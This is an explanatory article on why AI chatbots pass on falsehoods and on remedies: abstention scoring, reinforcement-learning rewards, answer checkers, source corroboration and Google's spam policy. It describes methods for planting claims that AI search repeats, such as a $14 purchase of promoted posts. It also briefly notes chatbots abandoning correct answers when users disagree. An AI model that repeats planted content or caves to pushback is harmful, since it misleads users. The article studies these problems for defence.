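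A model that gives retrieved text too much weight would still have trouble. If it treated each page as 171 times likelier to exist if its claim were true than if it were false, it would give Holm and Berg 49% each and might well reply that reports conflict. Claims that reliable pages contradict are therefore useful for testing how well a chatbot weighs its sources, but they reveal little about how readily it abstains.

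By that test, recent chatbots do fairly well. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an experiment it had run with NewsGuard. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

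NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

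The result doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025. NPR left out malicious prompts and tested six chatbots instead of ten or eleven, and both choices could have raised the score. NewsGuard had also already found a debunking rate of 75% in its July 2025 audit. But the NPR test is evidence against the idea that chatbots that answer readily will usually repeat whatever propaganda they find.

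NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, yet most of those summaries failed to debunk the claim, so a product can often withhold an answer and still be unreliable when it gives one.

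The failure rates in the NPR result and the Abu Dhabi experiment measure different things, although they look similar at roughly a quarter and a third. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, a planted page's content or link appeared in 31% of responses, and no other page contradicted it. Many of the planted pages failed because search engines never found them, whereas the state propaganda in the NPR result had already spread across websites and social media. A fair comparison would count only responses in which the chatbot had retrieved the false claim.

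NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, with better evidence that opposition matters. The paper found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR's own data contain a hint of the same pattern, since Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in responses that failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been little else to cite on the harder questions.

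### Full Fact's list of errors

Full Fact (2026) published a less reassuring analysis the same month. It lists 39 major errors that ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini made over five months when Full Fact staff asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online. Grok treated an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models did the same with an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly taken during the Artemis II Moon mission.

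Full Fact's list of errors doesn't contradict NPR's three-quarters, because it doesn't show how often chatbots get answers wrong. The questions also differed, since most of Full Fact's examples concern an image or a video. Artemis II was one of the most heavily covered events of the year, but at first there may have been no page about that particular fake. A well-covered subject can therefore contain a small void, and a chatbot can have plenty of information about the mission but no basis for judging the picture.

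Some errors look like guesses. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, Grok and ChatGPT placed it in Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called it an old video. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. That answer can't have come from the footage's false caption, which presented the fire as real. Replying "I can't tell where this comes from" would have helped here.

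In at least five cases, a chatbot repeated its error even after Full Fact had written about the image or video. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe the Artemis II picture as real, and Grok did the same with a fake photograph of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. These chatbots may not have searched, may have searched without finding the fact-check, or may have found it and given it too little weight. Only the last of these would be a fault in how the model weighs its sources.

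## What reduces guessing and the repetition of planted claims

A chatbot can pass on a falsehood because it guesses when it should abstain, relies too much on a bad source, or doesn't express its uncertainty. Most remedies address only one of these failures.

### Stating the scoring rule

Open rubrics address guessing by stating the scoring rule in the question itself. When errors carry no penalty, the rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess. Tests can then differ in whether they reward caution or boldness, because the prompt shows which applies.

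Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would make a more cautious version of a model look better to its developer. They created the cautious version with a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers ran four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. Each cell gives the average score without the check, then with it:

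| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy has a reason to leave it out. The first two columns of scores grade the same answers, so the check's effect can be calculated from them. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Claude's wrong answers fell from 30% to 20%, and its correct answers fell from 37% to 34%.

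When errors are penalised, the check improves scores even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped the models that didn't use the check, especially Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the scoring rule also removed the conflict with accuracy. When the stated rule had no penalty for errors, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini. This shows that a system given the rule can benefit from a second answer whether or not errors are penalised. It doesn't show that the check itself works best under every rule, because choosing the better answer is a different procedure.

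Models don't follow a stated rule very well, though. They abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but when it was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model. With a threshold of 65% or 85% in the prompt, it still answered 79% of a set of trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong.

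Kalai and colleagues also point out that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to everyday use. A model could learn to be careful only when given a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise. A company could state the rule for the user. *I-CALM* (2026) studies instructions of this kind, which describe the payoffs for answering and abstaining and ask for humility and truthfulness. They require no change to the model. But the company would have to decide how harmful an error is before knowing what the user will ask.

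Like any method based on repeated answers, the consistency check misses errors that recur every time, as many invented package names do. It also runs the model three times per question instead of once. It offers little protection against planted claims, because two attempts that retrieve the same false page will probably agree.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain if abstentions and errors receive different rewards. It is common to reuse the scoring rule with error penalties, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the correctness threshold.

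A fixed penalty teaches the model a single level of caution. A model that could take its risk threshold from the prompt would be more useful, because it could answer more or less cautiously as needed. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, varied the threshold during training to teach this, but the model behaved almost identically at every threshold. Some researchers concluded that one model lacks the capacity to handle every level of caution.

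A simpler explanation comes from He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The earlier method used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which subtracts a group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model abstains six times out of ten and gives four wrong answers:

| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
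|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.6 | −1.22 |
| 90% | −9 | −5.4 | −1.22 |

In every group with only two kinds of outcome, the division erases the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. The model learns nothing from a group with only one kind. Groups with all three kinds were rare and became rarer as training went on.

The researchers therefore dropped the division. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%. So they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, but this factor shrinks the largest penalties. By the end of training, the penalty for a wrong answer is t, which is never more than one point.

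They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold had little effect on models trained with ordinary rewards, a fixed penalty or the earlier method.

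This is a clear improvement in control, but 81% is still below the 90% specified in the prompt. Based on the averages, the model went from roughly 55 correct and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions to roughly 41 correct and 10 wrong, which is 14 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer errors. That is a large net benefit if an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, as a 90% threshold implies, but only a slight one if they count equally.

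### Training a separate checker

Another approach trains a second component to decide whether to show the chatbot's answer, without changing the chatbot itself. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Their "selector" receives only the question and the proposed answer, unlike Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, which uses a model's internal components. The selector learned from 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer is correct, and the system shows an answer only if the predicted probability exceeds the threshold.

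They also tested a filter that needs less compute. It asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts the resulting probability to match past accuracy. The table gives results per 100 TriviaQA questions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining scores zero.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
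|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45 | 34 | 21 | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 22 | 6 | 72 | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Cheap filter | 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 26 | 4 | 69 | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector answered 30.9% of the TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for the simpler filter, and its error rate among those answers was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. It therefore gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions without making more errors. But compared with simply stating the threshold, it gave about 19 fewer correct answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones.

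Terven and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results varied too much between training runs to establish a consistent gain from any of the changes they tried. This is weak evidence against the approach, because each run used only 504 questions. Their reward is also the one He and colleagues reach at the end of training, with b equal to 1, and He and colleagues' tests suggest that using it from the start makes it harder for a model to learn when to abstain. If every attempt in a group gives an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward removes the shift.

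The researchers also tested the selector on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that it had not learned from. It still beat the simpler filter, but 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and never answering would have scored higher. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses from the two sets, they found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording didn't match. Correcting those in NQ-Open brought the selector's score to about −0.004, which is close to zero but still no evidence that showing any answers was better than showing none.

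*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about training the model itself. It reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also address hidden doubt, by paying the model for stating its confidence accurately. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. A simple reward is

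R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 30% gets an average reward of 0.09, while one that states 90% gets −0.27. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward. The first term rewards correct answers, so a model can't raise its reward by choosing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

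He and colleagues compared their model, which was trained to follow thresholds, with RLCR, a method that trains models to report their confidence. The two had similar calibration at 4 billion parameters. At 30 billion, the threshold-trained model was less often overconfident and had a better overall score. Stated confidence is still useful to readers who want to see a doubtful answer and judge it themselves. But a product that should sometimes abstain also needs a rule for when a stated confidence, such as 30%, should lead it to say "I don't know" instead of answering.

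None of this training necessarily protects a chatbot from a false page. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies abstention training to questions that come with documents, letting the model reply "I don't know" when it is uncertain. If those documents are always accurate, the model never loses points for relying on them, and the training could even make it rely more on whatever it retrieves. A model would probably need to train on false documents as well to learn when to doubt what it retrieves.

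### Independent corroboration

A chatbot can guard against overtrust by requiring more than one source, but only if the sources are independent. In the bridge example, one page raised the probability that Holm was the designer from 10% to 25%. Suppose the chatbot finds more pages that credit her, and each is also three times more likely to exist if she designed the bridge than if she didn't. If different people wrote the pages from different evidence, two pages raise the probability to 50% and three raise it to 75%. If one person wrote all three, the probability should stay at 25%.

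Extra pages that seem to confirm a claim can be bought cheaply. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe paying a company $14 to promote a research topic they had made up. The company published posts about it on five public platforms within 28 minutes, and 13 posts in all. Within an hour, one AI search product had cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from them. This was a single purchase, so it can't show how often the method works.

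The number of posts also mattered less than where they appeared. In a separate experiment, one article on a site that AI search products often cite had more effect than over 20 similar posts on sites they seldom cite. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week. But Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited websites and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. A chatbot that required support from two well-known websites could therefore still rely on two posts by the same person.

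Websites can also agree on a false claim without anyone planning it. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for news about search engines. Perplexity reported a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's rankings that never happened, citing two marketing agencies' blogs. Ray suspects that an AI made up the update in one article and other automated sites copied it. To detect this, a chatbot would have to trace the claim to its origin, for example by comparing the articles' dates and wording and checking whether Google had announced the update.

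A strict corroboration rule would also suppress true information that few people have written about. The digital-literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories for which the only debunk was in Turkish. A chatbot found and summarised it for him, which a rule requiring two sources would have prevented. Such a rule could also suppress the first local report of a flood or the only detailed page on a rare disease.

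Suppose a chatbot answers 100 obscure questions, each from a single page, and 90 of the pages are right. A rule requiring two sources would block ten false answers and 90 true ones. Showing all the answers with the note "I found only one source for this" would keep the true ones but leave the reader to spot the false ones. The two-source rule makes sense when a false answer, such as a wrong dose, could cause serious harm, but it is excessive for the opening hours of a village museum.

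### Warnings, attribution and a second look

A note saying that the evidence is thin shows readers doubt that the answer would otherwise hide. It can limit the harm from trusting a chatbot too much while still giving readers the answer. Chatbots don't reliably add one. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, ChatGPT warned readers most often when the question was sceptical, in 7 of the 13 responses that used planted content. Gemini warned least often when the question was neutral, in 1 of 18.

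The warning also has to come early enough for people to read it. Morgan Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted it would help someone who must first scroll past seven statements repeating the disinformation. Putting "I found this claim on only one website" in the first sentence would help more than adding a "Context & caveats" section at the end.

Naming the source in the text tells readers what kind of evidence they have. When NPR asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. That information lets readers judge the answer even if they know nothing about the petition.

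A link helps less, because few people click it. Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* cites a 2025 Pew study in which people clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Those who click may not find the claim in the source. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine claims in AI Overviews. In a New York Times test that Ray describes, 56% of the correct AI Overviews linked to sources that didn't fully support them. The two figures are compatible, because if each claim had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, 56% of answers with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim.

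Users can also ask for a second look. Caulfield recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources, then summarise them. He says the second response is usually better, though he bases this on experience rather than measurement. His advice fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that models judge documents better when checking them is the only task. Ray likewise found that a chatbot questioned further about the "Perspectives" update seemed to indicate that the update didn't exist.

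The wording of such a request probably matters. Chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user disagrees, so "Check the evidence for this" seems safer than "I think that's wrong." Asking for a broader search may also backfire. When Guerra and colleagues added a request to prioritise newer discussions, the planted page appeared in 21 of Gemini's 56 answers, up from 18, and in 20 of Sonar Pro's, up from 18. ChatGPT's total stayed at 16. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to expect a broader search to protect against planted claims.

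Other people can help by filling the data void. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once the articles enter the training data. Because the articles supply missing evidence, they could help both a chatbot that guesses and one that relies on the wrong page. But someone has to notice the falsehood first, and training on the correction takes time.

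### What companies changed after the hoaxes

After Germain's hot-dog article, Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to poorer results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in those cases. If it succeeds, those searches will show no AI Overview, which would reduce both guessing and the repetition of planted claims.

On 15 May 2026, Google also changed its spam policy. According to Search Engine Land's comparison of the old and new wording, the old definition of spam covered attempts to deceive users or push pages up the rankings. The current policy also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that the update applies existing rules to AI answers and adds no new ones. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the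 change to the BBC's investigation, but reports Google's position that the update only clarifies rules the company already enforced.

The policy addresses overtrust by removing or demoting bad pages before the model reads them, but it doesn't make the model better at judging the pages that remain. Google also has to identify a page as spam before it can act, and a single joke article on a journalist's personal website is harder to spot than thousands of similar advertisements.

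Some changes are narrower. Microsoft's Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions NPR sent to the company. Google has updated some of its answers, though it objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Fixing the cases a journalist reports doesn't show that the product now handles similar questions correctly.

Ray noticed a more general safeguard when she asked ChatGPT about a real Google update from March 2026. GPT-5.4, then available only to paying users, limited some of its searches to the websites of two recognised experts. This could help against planted pages on subjects with known experts, though it would also exclude a newcomer who was right. The example comes from one question, and OpenAI has released newer models since. When ChatGPT repeated Ray's claim about an update she invented in January 2026, it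 also warned that the announcement didn't match Google's official communications. Google's AI Overview presented the claim as fact.

The best evidence of a change over time concerns companies that rank themselves first in their own lists of "best" products. Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions about business software on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June 2026. In 323 cases, an answer cited a company's own list, and in 224 of these (69%) the answer did not recommend that company. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that the share had reached 83% in Ray's later measurement.

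These figures suggest that self-praise now works less well on Google, but they don't establish that the May policy caused the change. Ray's first measurement came only a month before the policy, and she believes Google had already demoted many of these websites in ordinary search in January. The answers may also have always favoured well-known brands, regardless of the lists. Ray acknowledges that outsiders can't determine the reason. Rijo notes that Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject because she works with companies that Google has penalised.

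The software results also don't show whether an article like Germain's would still succeed. A question about the best survey software has many sources and several famous candidates, so Google can ignore a company's opinion of itself and still give an answer. A question about hot-dog-eating journalists has no other sources or candidates to draw on. Ray's finding about the "Perspectives" update is discouraging, because chatbots still described the update as real months after she had publicly reported the error, though that was before the May policy.

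Google's apparent solution also puts little-known companies at a disadvantage. In the examples Ray examined, the brands Google recommended usually had far more links and mentions on other sites than the ones it left out. Favouring such brands makes it harder for a seller to promote itself with one biased page, but it would also exclude a new company with a better product. A list the company publishes to promote itself might even help its competitors, because Google can cite the list while recommending the better-known brands on it.
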